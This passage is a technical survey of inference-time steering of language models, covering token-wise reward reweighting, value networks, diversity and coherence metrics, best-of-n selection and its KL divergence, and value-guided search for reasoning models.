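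They also argue that filtering is less sensitive than reweighting to errors in the value network. If predictions can be wrong by up to 0.1, reweighting at λ = 10 can misplace as much as 46% of the probability at one position. The filter misplaces none unless a token's true value is within 0.1 of the threshold, but in that case it can misplace more. With a threshold of 0.45 in the soup example, underrating "fine" by 0.1 removes it and shifts 75% of the probability to "superb".

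Their experiment does not settle the matter. They added random noise to the predictions, and the filter produced a higher share of safe answers than reweighting in 14 of 15 comparisons. But reweighting used λ = 0.2, which can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22, so noise could hardly affect it. On one dataset, the strongest noise lowered the filter's share of safe answers from 93.5% to 87.5%, while reweighting's stayed at 79.5%.

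## What reweighting costs in coherence and diversity

KL divergence measures how far steering has shifted a model's output distribution, not whether the text has become worse. A consistent change of tone can produce the same divergence as text that has become nonsense. Researchers therefore measure coherence and diversity directly, though each measure misses something a reader would notice.

### Measuring coherence

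The most common measure is perplexity under a second language model. For a text of m tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/m) × sum over all tokens of ln p(token | text before it) )

A perplexity of 12 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely options. Unusual wording raises perplexity even when the wording is good, and repetition lowers it, because a phrase that has appeared twice is easy to predict the third time. Perplexity sometimes improves while the text gets worse. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) describes a way to make a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage at once, follow a required format. Stronger guidance lowered perplexity from 73.6 to 60.0, but a separate fluency score fell from 39.4 to 35.8.

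Another measure compares the continuation with its prompt. An embedding model turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is higher when the meanings are closer. This detects answers that drift off the subject but misses bad grammar and contradictions, and an answer that only repeats the question scores very well.

Human raters or a language model judge can notice all these faults. But a single overall rating combines coherence with helpfulness, so a more helpful answer can score well even if it is less fluent.

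### Measuring diversity

Researchers usually measure diversity within a text by dividing the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) by the total number of n-grams. "Very nice and very nice and very nice" contains seven bigrams (n = 2), of which three are different, so its score is 0.43. Random words would score close to 1. Longer texts tend to score lower because common phrases recur.

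Ten identical answers can each score 1 on a measure of repetition within an answer, so variety between answers needs its own measure. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) pools all the answers before counting bigrams, which lowers the score when answers share phrases. Other papers compare answers to the same prompt in pairs. ROUGE-L, for example, is based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order, so it counts a paraphrase as a new answer. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) captures meaning more closely by averaging the distance between embeddings and counting the different strategies the answers use.

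The entropy of the next-token distribution can be measured without generating full texts. But a choice between synonyms raises it even when the meaning stays the same, so it can disagree with measures of content. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on human preferences and found that the number of functionally different answers held steady or rose, whereas earlier work had reported that token entropy fell.

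### Reward-Augmented Decoding

In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) measured fluency and distinct n-grams at many steering strengths. Their system applies the exponential rule to the k most likely tokens and discards the rest. They trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, as the value network on human-labelled texts. Each prefix got the label of its whole text, as in CD-FUDGE, but an error at the twentieth token counted twenty times as much as an error at the first.

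The value network processes text only from left to right, so it can store its computations for earlier tokens and process just the new candidate. With 20 candidates per position, steering added about 3% to the computation needed to run LLaMA 65B.

In the first test, GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The online service Perspective scored their toxicity, and the larger GPT-2 XL computed their perplexity.

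| | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct bigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.7% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| k = 20, λ = 10 | 7.6% | 12.5 | 0.81 |
| k = 20, λ = 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| k = 20, λ = 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.76 |
| k = 50, λ = 10 | 6.9% | 16.9 | 0.84 |
| k = 50, λ = 100 | 0.4% | 19.0 | 0.84 |
| k = 50, λ = 300 | 0.1% | 32.8 | 0.79 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 |

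The strengths are high because the predicted rewards lie between 0 and 1 and often differ little between candidates. At λ = 100, a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

With 20 candidates, raising λ from 10 to 100 removed nearly all the remaining toxicity and increased perplexity by little more than one point. Raising it further to 300 removed almost no more toxicity and added another six points of perplexity. The share of distinct bigrams had already dropped at λ = 10 and did not change between λ = 10 and λ = 100. The drop was smaller with 50 candidates, so the limit on candidates probably caused most of it. Deng and Raffel do not specify whether they counted bigrams within each continuation or across all 25, so the score may reflect both repetition within a text and similarity between texts.

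Changing the sentiment of a text reduced coherence and diversity more than keeping it harmless did, probably because a harmless prompt already has many harmless continuations, while a negative prompt makes most positive continuations improbable. The base model never continued the negative prompts positively. With 20 candidates, steering at λ = 10 produced positive continuations 20% of the time, and λ = 60 raised this to 53%. Between those settings, perplexity rose from 12.9 to 25.1 and distinct bigrams fell from 0.79 to 0.73. In one sample, the steered model wrote that the iron and lead industries provide "a great deal of economic and social support", then began another phrase with "a great" before reaching its 20-token limit.

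### ARGS

*ARGS* (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model to score the unfinished text and adds λ times this score to the log-probability of each of the k most likely tokens. A greedy version takes the token with the highest total. A sampled version divides the totals by a temperature of 0.7, converts them to probabilities and draws a token at random from the resulting distribution. A temperature below 1 favours the tokens with the highest totals.

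The main test used LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on the preferred answers in Anthropic's data, with k = 10 and λ = 1.5. Diversity here is the share of bigrams in an answer that are distinct, multiplied by the same shares for trigrams and four-word runs. Coherence is the cosine similarity between prompt and answer.

| | Reward | Diversity within an answer | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no reward | 5.73 | 0.619 | 0.544 |
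| Top-k sampling, no reward | 5.48 | 0.783 | 0.551 |
| ARGS, greedy | 6.87 | 0.670 | 0.526 |
| ARGS, sampled | 6.56 | 0.772 | 0.525 |

Coherence fell slightly in both comparisons. It fell further when Khanov and colleagues raised λ, and beyond a certain strength the reward fell too. They suspect that strong steering favours tokens that help immediately at the expense of the answer as a whole. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses ARGS as a baseline at milder strengths of 0.5 and 1.0.

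Greedy ARGS produced more diverse text than greedy decoding without a reward, because the unsteered model often repeated itself. When prompted about a Christmas light show, the unsteered model's response contained the same question about strings of lights three times, while ARGS produced a plan. ARGS was sometimes repetitive too. Its answer about winter gloves contained seven consecutive sentences beginning "They are also" and described the gloves as durable three times.

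The higher reward also overstates the improvement, because the model that scored the answers is the same one that steered the sampling. GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts and rated greedy ARGS at least as good as unsteered greedy decoding 64% of the time. It rated greedy ARGS at least as good as ordinary top-k sampling, which had a much lower reward, only 54% of the time.

### Why a finished-text reward model is a poor guide

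Training a reward model on pairs of finished answers minimises

−ln σ( reward of the preferred answer − reward of the rejected answer )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. A difference of 2, for example, gives 0.88. Unfinished answers do not appear in the formula. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model can therefore minimise it and still give fragments any scores whatever.

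In an extreme example, the reward model scores every fragment zero and gives only the finished text its proper reward, so the base model writes unguided until the last token. A reward model that scored fragments erratically would do more damage, because it would steer the text in directions unrelated to quality.

The theorem describes the worst case that training permits, but real reward models do better. They score partial and complete texts with the same weights, and half an answer often resembles a short complete one. This is presumably why ARGS raises rewards at all, and why it beat Controlled Decoding in Wang and colleagues' retest.

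Rashid and colleagues' system, PARGS, makes the scores of fragments more reliable by training the reward model further on pairs of equal-length prefixes, each labelled according to the answer it came from. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores then determines the probability that the first belongs to the preferred answer. Like a value network, the reward model predicts how an answer will turn out, but it is trained on the endings in the preference data instead of the base model's own. Rashid and colleagues also show that, with this reward model, the reweighting rule is a ratio of two different optima, one for the text with the new token and one for the text without it. The rule therefore does not reproduce the best distribution over whole answers. Doing so requires the soft value.

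When GPT-2 Large summarized Reddit posts, a separate reward model scored the summaries at 1.57 with ARGS and 2.06 with the greedy version of PARGS, with standard errors of about 0.2. Both methods always take the top-scored token, so the gain most likely comes from training on prefixes. In English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, while greedy PARGS raised it to 33.2, but these differences are within the margins of error.

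### Variety between answers, and later measurements

Few studies of token-wise steering measure how much answers to the same prompt differ. Rashid and colleagues had three systems write ten answers to each of 50 prompts and measured the overlap between every pair with ROUGE-L, where a lower score means more variety.

| | Average overlap (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|
| Base model, top-k sampling | 0.230 ± 0.011 |
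| DPO | 0.206 ± 0.006 |
| PARGS | 0.203 ± 0.008 |

Steering did not make the answers more alike, and may have made them slightly more varied. The evidence for more variety is weak, because overlap in wording also falls when answers become longer or less coherent. A slight increase would fit Zhou and colleagues' suspicion, based on their voting results, that Q♯ made a 70B model's solutions more varied.

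More recent work has mostly kept the older measures. *Collab* (2025), which switches between several language models as it generates text, reports repetition within answers and similarity between prompt and answer. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) steers a model that describes images to mention fewer things that are not in the picture. Perplexity changed little across the steering strengths tested, rising slightly at some of the higher ones.

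Diffusion language models show a similar pattern over a wider range. In *Commitment Before Realization* (2026), a guidance weight of 0.5 gave the lowest perplexity on all seven tasks. For sentiment, perplexity fell from 84 without guidance to 31. At a weight of 4, it was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum. Mild steering can therefore make text more predictable, while strong steering quickly makes it less so. Only this general pattern applies to value networks, because the guidance in the paper did not come from one.

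*FastGuide* (2026) uses a reward and identifies a problem specific to diffusion models. These models can fill in several tokens at once, choosing each without taking the others into account, and the reward guidance made tokens proposed together less compatible. Token-wise reweighting avoids this because it scores each candidate after all the earlier tokens are fixed.

### Narrowing that the objective itself produces

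Reweighting would reduce diversity somewhat even with a perfect value network. Suppose the base model writes 100 different answers to a prompt with equal probability, and ten of them have a reward of 1 and the rest 0. At λ = 5, the best distribution over whole answers gives the ten good ones 94% of the probability. The chance that two independent answers are identical rises from 1% to about 9%. PPO, or any other method that reached the same optimum, would narrow the output just as much. The same narrowing occurs in the restaurant review example at λ = 10, where "superb" has 94% of the probability although every predicted value is exact.

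Researchers disagree about whether the objective must lead to a single kind of answer. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes the loss of variety to the usual form of KL divergence, which averages over the steered model's choices. In its experiments, training with that form produced one style of solution, while averaging over the base model's choices produced several. However, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every option the base model could choose.

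That guarantee is weak, since a probability of one in a billion satisfies it. But the formula for the optimum also multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so their relative odds stay as they were in the base model. In the example, the ten good answers remain equally likely at any λ. If a model collapses to one of several equally good styles, the cause is therefore more likely to be the training process than the objective. When rewards differ, the optimum itself can become concentrated if the KL penalty is weak or the rewards are sharply peaked, as *ProteinZero* (2025) notes.

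Experiments isolate this narrowing less cleanly than the calculation does. In the toxicity test, PPO reduced the share of distinct bigrams from 0.85 to 0.80. Reward-Augmented Decoding with 50 candidates and λ = 20 kept the share at 0.84 and produced toxic continuations for slightly fewer prompts (3.5%, against PPO's 4.4%). Most of PPO's loss was therefore avoidable, unless the variety in the Reward-Augmented Decoding text came from odd wording, which is possible given its higher perplexity of 17.0. Khanov and colleagues compared methods on a set of Reddit questions, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. At similar rewards, diversity differed greatly between methods, at 0.322 for ARGS, 0.247 for PPO and 0.096 for DPO.

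Lowering the steering strength counters this kind of narrowing but also lowers the reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports the same tradeoff for training with a KL penalty. The penalty preserves diversity if the base model is reasonably capable, but it lowers accuracy on the training tasks.

How much accuracy is lost by preserving diversity depends on the base model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with a strong KL penalty and compared it with replay, which trains the model again on correct solutions it found earlier. On a planning task, where the base model's diversity was already 0.91, the penalty gave more diversity than replay (0.93 against 0.56) and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts (83% against 80%). On a mathematical task, the penalty again gave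 more diversity (0.10 against 0.04) but solved only 21% of problems, against 82% for replay.

Weaker reweighting also cannot restore variety that the base model lacks. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers per question from Qwen3-14B-Instruct and grouped them by shared bigrams. Ordinary sampling gave 3.6 groups on average, and none of the three other settings gave more. But all three were stricter than ordinary sampling, so the test doesn't show whether a higher temperature would help.

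### Damage from errors in the value network

Errors in the value network's estimates mainly harm coherence, and strong steering magnifies them. The risk is greatest with unlikely tokens, because the network's estimates are least reliable for them and a long list of candidates makes the network more likely to overrate a bad one.

The best evidence comes from comparing the two candidate limits in the toxicity test. At λ = 10, perplexity was 34% higher with 50 candidates than with 20. Steering was mild at this strength, so most of the gap probably comes from sampling less likely tokens. At λ = 300, the gap was 64%, but toxicity did not differ between the two limits. One would expect the gap to widen with stronger steering if the 30 extra candidates were scored less accurately.

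LLaMA splits text into tokens differently from GPT-2, and Deng and Raffel suspect that the unfamiliar divisions distorted the GPT-2 value network's scores. Lowering LLaMA 65B's average toxicity score to 0.133 took λ = 500, which raised perplexity from 10.4 to 28.6 and reduced distinct bigrams from 0.80 to 0.70. GPT-2 Large reached a similar toxicity score of 0.148 at λ = 100, with a perplexity of 13.7. The base models differ in other ways too, but if the value network worked equally well with both, the better language model should not lose more fluency than the worse one. Deng and Raffel recommend using a value network from the same family as the base model.

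Errors also build up, because each badly chosen token becomes part of the text that the base model continues. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) shows this with a different kind of guidance, which steers a model away from the predictions of a weaker reference. A strength of about 0.5 worked best when the model only scored given answers to multiple-choice questions, but only strengths between 0.2 and 0.3 worked well when it wrote its own text. Reducing the guidance wherever the top-ranked token was clearly ahead of the second made maximum strengths of 0.5 to 1.0 usable, which agrees with the reasoning behind sparse steering.

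Lowering the strength (λ) or the number of candidate tokens (k) limits the damage, but a smaller k is not always better. In the sentiment test, 20 candidates at λ = 60 and 50 candidates at λ = 30 both gave a perplexity of 25 and had almost the same success on negative prompts (53% and 52%), but the share of distinct bigrams was 0.73 with 20 candidates and 0.81 with 50. When the base model assigns low probability to most suitable tokens, a small k excludes them, and the system needs a higher strength to get the same result from the remaining candidates.

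### Loss from always taking the top-scored token

The optimum of the objective is a distribution, but greedy selection always takes the most probable token at each position, which reduces variety with or without a reward. In the LLaMA test, switching from sampling to greedy decoding lowered diversity within an answer by 0.164 without a reward and by 0.102 with ARGS steering. Adding the reward while still sampling lowered it by only 0.011, and part of that may be due to the smaller number of candidates. Nearly all the diversity that greedy ARGS loses compared with ordinary sampling is therefore due to how it picks tokens. Greedy selection also reduced diversity in the original LLaMA, without fine-tuning, from 0.700 with sampled ARGS to 0.611 with greedy ARGS.

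Between answers, the loss is total, because a greedy system gives the same answer every time it receives the same prompt.

Sampling instead of decoding greedily is the obvious remedy and has little downside. For ARGS, it reduced the reward from 6.87 to 6.56 and left coherence unchanged. For PARGS, the sampled summaries had a higher reward than the greedy ones (2.36 against 2.06), though the difference is about the size of the errors. A temperature below 1 brings back some of the problem. A temperature of 0.7, for example, multiplies the effective steering strength by 1.4 and also sharpens the base model's distribution, which is not part of the objective.

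### When a loss of diversity is harmless

In the example of the 100 answers, steering mostly removes answers that earned no reward. If the reward is right, losing them does no harm, and the same applies to toxic continuations and wrong answers to an arithmetic problem. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* goes further and treats variety as a defect when a task has a well-specified answer.

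Losing diversity can matter a great deal when the model is writing a story, listing ideas or answering a question on which reasonable people differ. If the reward model slightly prefers cheerful endings, strong steering will remove sad endings that readers would have liked as much. Distinct n-grams and entropy don't show whether steering has removed good answers or bad ones. To find out, a judge who did not supply the reward has to compare the answers that steering has made rare with those it has made common.

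## How reweighting compares with best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection, like reweighting, makes some answers more common and others rarer, so KL divergence can put the two methods on one scale.

### The divergence of best-of-n

Rank every answer the base model could write from worst to best, and let u be the probability that a single draw is no better than a given answer. The best of n draws is no better than that answer only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the answer's base probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, the very best answers become four times as likely and the median answer half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns gives

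KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 128, this is 3.86 nats.

The derivation assumes that no answer is likely to turn up twice among the n draws. Many papers nevertheless treated the formula as exact, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Suppose the base model has just two answers, one good and one bad, and writes each half the time. At most, best-of-n returns the good one every time, which is a divergence of 0.69 nats from the base model however large n is. The formula is only slightly too high for long, open-ended answers, because each is very improbable, but it is much too high for short factual ones. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula was already much too high at n = 20.

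### Close to the best reward for its divergence

For any given divergence from the base model, the distribution with the highest average reward multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential of its reward. Best-of-n uses a different factor but gets almost the same result. Its win rate is how often the selected answer has a higher reward than a single answer from the base model. If best-of-4 draws four answers and the base model draws a fifth, the best of the five is among the first four 80% of the time. In general, the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). Best-of-4 reaches 80% at a divergence of 0.64 nats. The exponential distribution that maximises the win rate at that divergence would reach 80.4%, so even perfect steering would improve on best-of-4 by less than half a percentage point.

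*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for very long texts. If n equals e raised to the permitted divergence, the average rewards of best-of-n and the exponential distribution converge as the text gets longer. The proof assumes that the model draws each token independently of the earlier ones and that the reward is a sum of scores for single tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models whose next token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring stretches of text. That is closer to a real language model, but many rewards, such as whether a proof is correct, are not sums of scores for separate phrases. The two distributions also become close only per token, so the total difference between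 them can keep growing. The required n also grows exponentially with length. At a divergence of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer would need an n of about 22,000.

These results suggest that reweighting can do little better than best-of-n at equal divergence, provided that best-of-n selects with the right reward. Reweighting can still use less compute and reach higher divergences. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers to reach a divergence of 10 nats, whereas a steered model gets there by raising λ, which takes no extra compute.

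Even among methods that draw whole answers, using less computation doesn't always mean diverging less from the base model. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a method that keeps drawing until an answer's reward passes a threshold. If a quarter of the base model's answers pass, this method takes four draws on average and has a win rate of 87.5%, compared with 80% for best-of-4. But its divergence is 1.39 nats, while best-of-7 reaches the same win rate with a divergence of 1.09 nats.

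### Computation, waiting time and training

A network's computation per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so billions of parameters can serve as the unit of cost. For each token of the final answer, the two methods cost

reweighting: base model + k × value network

best-of-n: n × (base model + scorer)

k is the number of candidate tokens, and the scorer is the reward model that scores each finished answer. Both lines are for networks that store their computations for earlier tokens. The table gives the n at which the two methods use the same amount of compute, assuming the scorer is as large as the value network.

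| Base model | Value network | Candidates scored | Reweighting | Each answer in best-of-n | Break-even n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 20 | 147 | 14 | 10.5 |
| 7B | 1B | 20 | 27 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 7B | 1B | 20, at a fifth of positions | 11 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 7B | 1B | All, in one pass | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 70B | 1B | 20 | 90 | 71 | 1.3 |

Reweighting takes more compute than best-of-8, which is often a strong baseline, when the value network is as large as the base model. With a 1B-parameter network, it takes less compute than best-of-4. If that network scores the whole vocabulary at once, as in FaRMA, reweighting takes about as much compute as generating and scoring a single answer.

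Best-of-n can take less time than its total computation suggests. Han and colleagues reported that best-of-128 took more than four times as long as their 7B value network with 20 candidates. By the count above, it should have taken at least six times as long, even if scoring the answers took no time. This is probably because processors handle many answers at once more efficiently than a single one. With enough memory, best-of-n writes all its answers in parallel and finishes soon after the longest. Reweighting can score its candidates in parallel, but the base model must wait for the scores before continuing, so a 200-token answer takes 400 sequential steps. On a busy server this matters less, because other users' requests would fill the spare capacity, and the cost of serving an answer again depends on total computation.

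Reweighting has the advantage when someone reads the text as it appears, because it can show each token at once.

The value network also has to be trained, whereas best-of-n can use an existing reward model or rule. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates such one-time compute from the compute used for each sample. How many answers it takes to recover the training compute depends on how many samples best-of-n would draw. For example, a 1B network could be trained in one pass over 96,000 answers from a 7B model, the size of Han and colleagues' largest training set. Each training token takes about 7 units of compute to generate, 1 to score and 3 to train on. Reweighting saves 101 units per token compared with best-of-16, so it recovers the training compute after about 10,500 answers of similar length. The saving over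 best-of-4 is only 5 units per token, which raises the number to more than 200,000 answers.

### When good answers are rare

Reweighting has its largest possible advantage on tasks that the base model almost never completes. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) describe a task in which the base model picks each letter of a text from a, b and c with equal probability, and the text is acceptable if it contains no c.

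The chance that a text of 20 letters contains no c is (2/3)²⁰, so it takes about 3,325 full texts on average to get an acceptable one. Best-of-n with n = 3,325 would still fail 37% of the time. An exact value network gives any text containing a c a value of zero, so the program can draw one letter at a time and redraw it if it is a c. That takes 1.5 letter draws per position on average, or 30 for the whole text.

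Two quantities describe the difference. Both compare the base model with a target distribution, which here is the base model restricted to acceptable texts.

- Sequence-level coverage is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any whole answer. In this task it is 1.5²⁰, or 3,325.
- Token-level coverage is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next token. Here it is 1.5.

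A larger coverage figure means that the base model covers the target less well. Accepting or rejecting whole answers takes more draws as the sequence-level figure grows. Sampling token by token with an exact value network takes a number of draws roughly equal to the token-level figure times the length of the text. The token-level figure never exceeds the sequence-level figure, and the gap can grow exponentially with length.

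A low success rate alone does not guarantee such a gap. If a correct answer depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of 0.001, both figures are 1,000, and a system that scores only the 20 most likely tokens might not consider the right one. If the base model succeeds one time in five, best-of-n needs only about five answers on average, so reweighting can save little computation.

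The calculation also depends on the value network being exact. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a network that ignores the last token of a text but accurately values the rest. All candidates for the next token then get the same score, so steering reproduces the base model. In the three-letter task, this would again require the full 3,325 draws.

Smaller errors reduce the advantage gradually. Suppose the network gives c a tenth of the value it gives a or b, instead of zero. The steered model then picks c 4.8% of the time, and 38% of its 20-letter texts are acceptable, which is still far more than the base model produces. But the errors build up over an answer, and at 200 letters only about one text in 17,000 is acceptable. Scoring errors don't build up this way in best-of-n, because it scores only finished text.

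Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a method that can erase tokens as well as add them. They compared it with block-wise selection on completing sequences of brackets, using about the same number of base-model queries for each method. No setting of block-wise selection they tried beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers.

### Errors in the reward

Choosing answers by a learned reward also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose one answer in a thousand is nonsense that the reward model scores 1, and all the others score 0.5. Best-of-n returns nonsense about 1% of the time at n = 10, 12% at n = 128 and 63% at n = 1,000. Exact steering has the same weakness, producing nonsense about 1% of the time at λ = 5, 13% at λ = 10 and 96% at λ = 20.

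Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show this over-optimisation on GSM8K. They collected 512 answers to each of 1,319 test problems from three base models and selected among them with a general reward model. The score of the selected answer kept rising with n, while its accuracy peaked and then fell. A developer therefore cannot use the score to choose n. The researchers propose estimating the true reward at each candidate n from a set of answers whose quality is known, and using a single draw unless the improvement is statistically reliable.

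The best-of-n estimate works because best-of-n changes an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's rank among the base model's answers. Reweighting has no such shortcut. The reweighting program could compute an answer's factor by multiplying the changes in probability at each token, but over hundreds of tokens these products would vary so much from answer to answer that the estimate would be very noisy. In practice, a developer would have to generate and judge new answers at each λ.

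How much does an imperfect reward model limit any method? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, answer this for the average true reward. They measure the reward model's error as its mean squared difference from the true reward on the base model's answers. They then compare the selected answers with those of some better model. Its coverage is the average, over its own answers, of its probability for the answer divided by the base model's. They prove that for any method there are cases in which it falls short of the better model by at least

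¼ × √(coverage × mean squared error)

With a coverage of 100 and a squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is 0.25. Best-of-n can achieve the best possible guarantee with a well-chosen n, but only if the ratio of probabilities is limited for every answer, not just on average. Its performance can get worse once n passes a critical value. Huang and colleagues propose a form of rejection sampling that penalises large increases in an answer's probability, and prove that its performance does not get worse as n grows.

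Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n because they measure success differently, by the true win rate against the base model. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks a pair of the base model's answers. This error measure fits the way developers train reward models, and doubling all the scores does not change it. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The two results are compatible because a rare but extremely good answer can raise the average reward a great deal while hardly changing the win rate.

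A large n is still harmful in both analyses. As a simple remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing many answers and returning a random one from the top fraction. In the example with the nonsense answer, using the top 5% would return nonsense 2% of the time, regardless of the number of answers.

Neither paper's guarantees for best-of-n carry over to reweighting, because they assume a method that draws complete answers and looks up their rewards. They do not cover the errors a value network makes when it scores unfinished text. The lower limits on the shortfall probably do apply, because they arise from the reward model's lack of information about true quality, and a value network trained on its scores lacks the same information. Sriraman and Block's lower limit on the number of complete answers required does not apply, because reweighting with a value network can avoid drawing them, as the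 three-letter task shows.

Errors in the reward model's scores can therefore affect both methods, but reweighting can also be affected by errors in the value network's predictions of those scores. Lowering λ limits the damage from both kinds of error in reweighting.

### Why two papers disagreed about token-wise steering

Mudgal and colleagues found that token-wise steering for helpfulness and harmlessness gained little over training-based methods, while Han and colleagues found it about as good as best-of-128. Part of the disagreement comes from what they measured, and both findings could be true of one system. Mudgal and colleagues plotted win rates against KL divergence, so a method did well only if it stayed close to the base model. Best-of-n is nearly unbeatable on that measure, while steering by plain value is not optimal. Han and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers directly, so a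 steered model could tie with best-of-128 even after moving much further from the base model than 3.86 nats.

Best-of-128 may also have been a weaker baseline than it looks. If 128 samples were enough for selection to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a smaller n might have produced answers that GPT-4 judged better.

This does not explain why token-wise steering clearly beat PPO and DPO in one paper and barely did so in the other. The papers used different base models (PaLM 2-XXS and 7B LLaMA models) and different judges (PaLM 2-L and GPT-4). Han and colleagues' PPO baseline for dialogue was also poor because its training never became stable.

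They also trained their value networks differently, but a later experiment suggests that this doesn't matter much. Iterative Value Refinement compared the CD-FUDGE target with Value Augmented Sampling on one base model with one judge. Value Augmented Sampling had the higher win rate against the base model, but by less than four percentage points, which is far too little to make a weak method match best-of-128.

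The value networks' accuracy is a more likely explanation, although the papers measured it in incompatible ways. Mudgal and colleagues' networks matched human preferences clearly less often than the reward model did. Later results vary as widely as the original ones. Token-wise steering brought a substantial gain in the Iterative Value Refinement tests, but little or none in the 2026 retest of Controlled Decoding with the original reward. Han and colleagues showed that token-wise steering can work well, but a developer can't assume that a new value network will be good enough.

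### Search with reasoning models

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so scoring every candidate token takes a lot of compute. With a base model and a value network of 1.5 billion parameters each, scoring 20 candidates per token takes as much compute as writing 21 complete answers, and a majority vote can choose among those answers without a value network.

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include the first two from *Q♯*, therefore selects among blocks of 4,096 tokens. The search keeps several unfinished answers, writes two continuations of each, keeps those the value network rates highest, and repeats until the answers are complete. A vote then decides the result, with each answer weighted by its predicted chance of being correct.

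To train the value network, the researchers used DeepSeek models of four sizes to write 14 attempts at each of about 45,000 mathematics problems. They cut each attempt at four random points and had the smallest model finish it from each point. The network learned to predict whether the finished answer would be correct, incorrect or too long to complete. The dataset contains 2.5 million pieces of reasoning and over 30 billion tokens, so producing it takes considerable computation.

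The test had 120 problems from four competitions for school students. The table gives average accuracy, with the sampling budget measured in complete answers.

| Base model | Budget | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Value-Guided Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 256 | 39.7% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 128 | 50.5% | – | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 64 | 59.6% | – | 61.0% |

A single answer from the 1.5B model was correct 19.4% of the time, so most of the improvement came from voting alone. For that model, the value network added six points to the majority vote. Weighting the votes on independently written answers accounted for 3.5 of them, and guiding the search for the other 2.5. (The paper's abstract gives a budget of 64 for the figure of 45.7%, while its results table gives 256.)

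The advantage was much smaller for the 14B model, and on one of the four competitions search did worse than majority voting, scoring 59.6% against 67.0%. This may be because the network had learned to predict how the 1.5B model would finish an answer. The smaller budget may also have contributed.

The quality of the value network mattered more than its size. With the 1.5B base model, search using two existing 7-billion-parameter process reward models reached only 40.2% and 41.6%, hardly better than a majority vote.

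Wang and colleagues say that their search also beats best-of-n. They found that ending the search with a weighted vote worked much better than returning the highest-scoring answer. This would make sense if the network often overrates the answer it scores highest, since a vote dilutes such mistakes.

They estimate that scoring takes far less than 1% as much computation as writing, because the system needs scores only at the ends of blocks. This seems too low, because the network has to read a whole block to score its end, and a network as large as the base model does about as much arithmetic to read a token as the base model does to write it. Reading is still much faster, because the network can process the whole block in parallel.

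Since the method selects blocks, its success does not show that reweighting single tokens would help a reasoning model.

### Steering and selecting together

The two methods can complement each other because steering makes acceptable texts common enough to find, and selection then removes the remaining mistakes. In the three-letter task with the imperfect network, 38% of the steered texts were acceptable. Drawing ten of them and checking each for a c would almost always produce an acceptable text, whereas best-of-10 on the base model would almost always fail.

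Combining steering with best-of-n selection works best if the final selection uses information that the value network lacks, such as an exact check of the answer. When Q♯'s value network chose among finished answers, also using it to steer their generation added almost nothing, probably because the selection already used most of the network's information. Sparse steering made best-of-n faster but used more memory.

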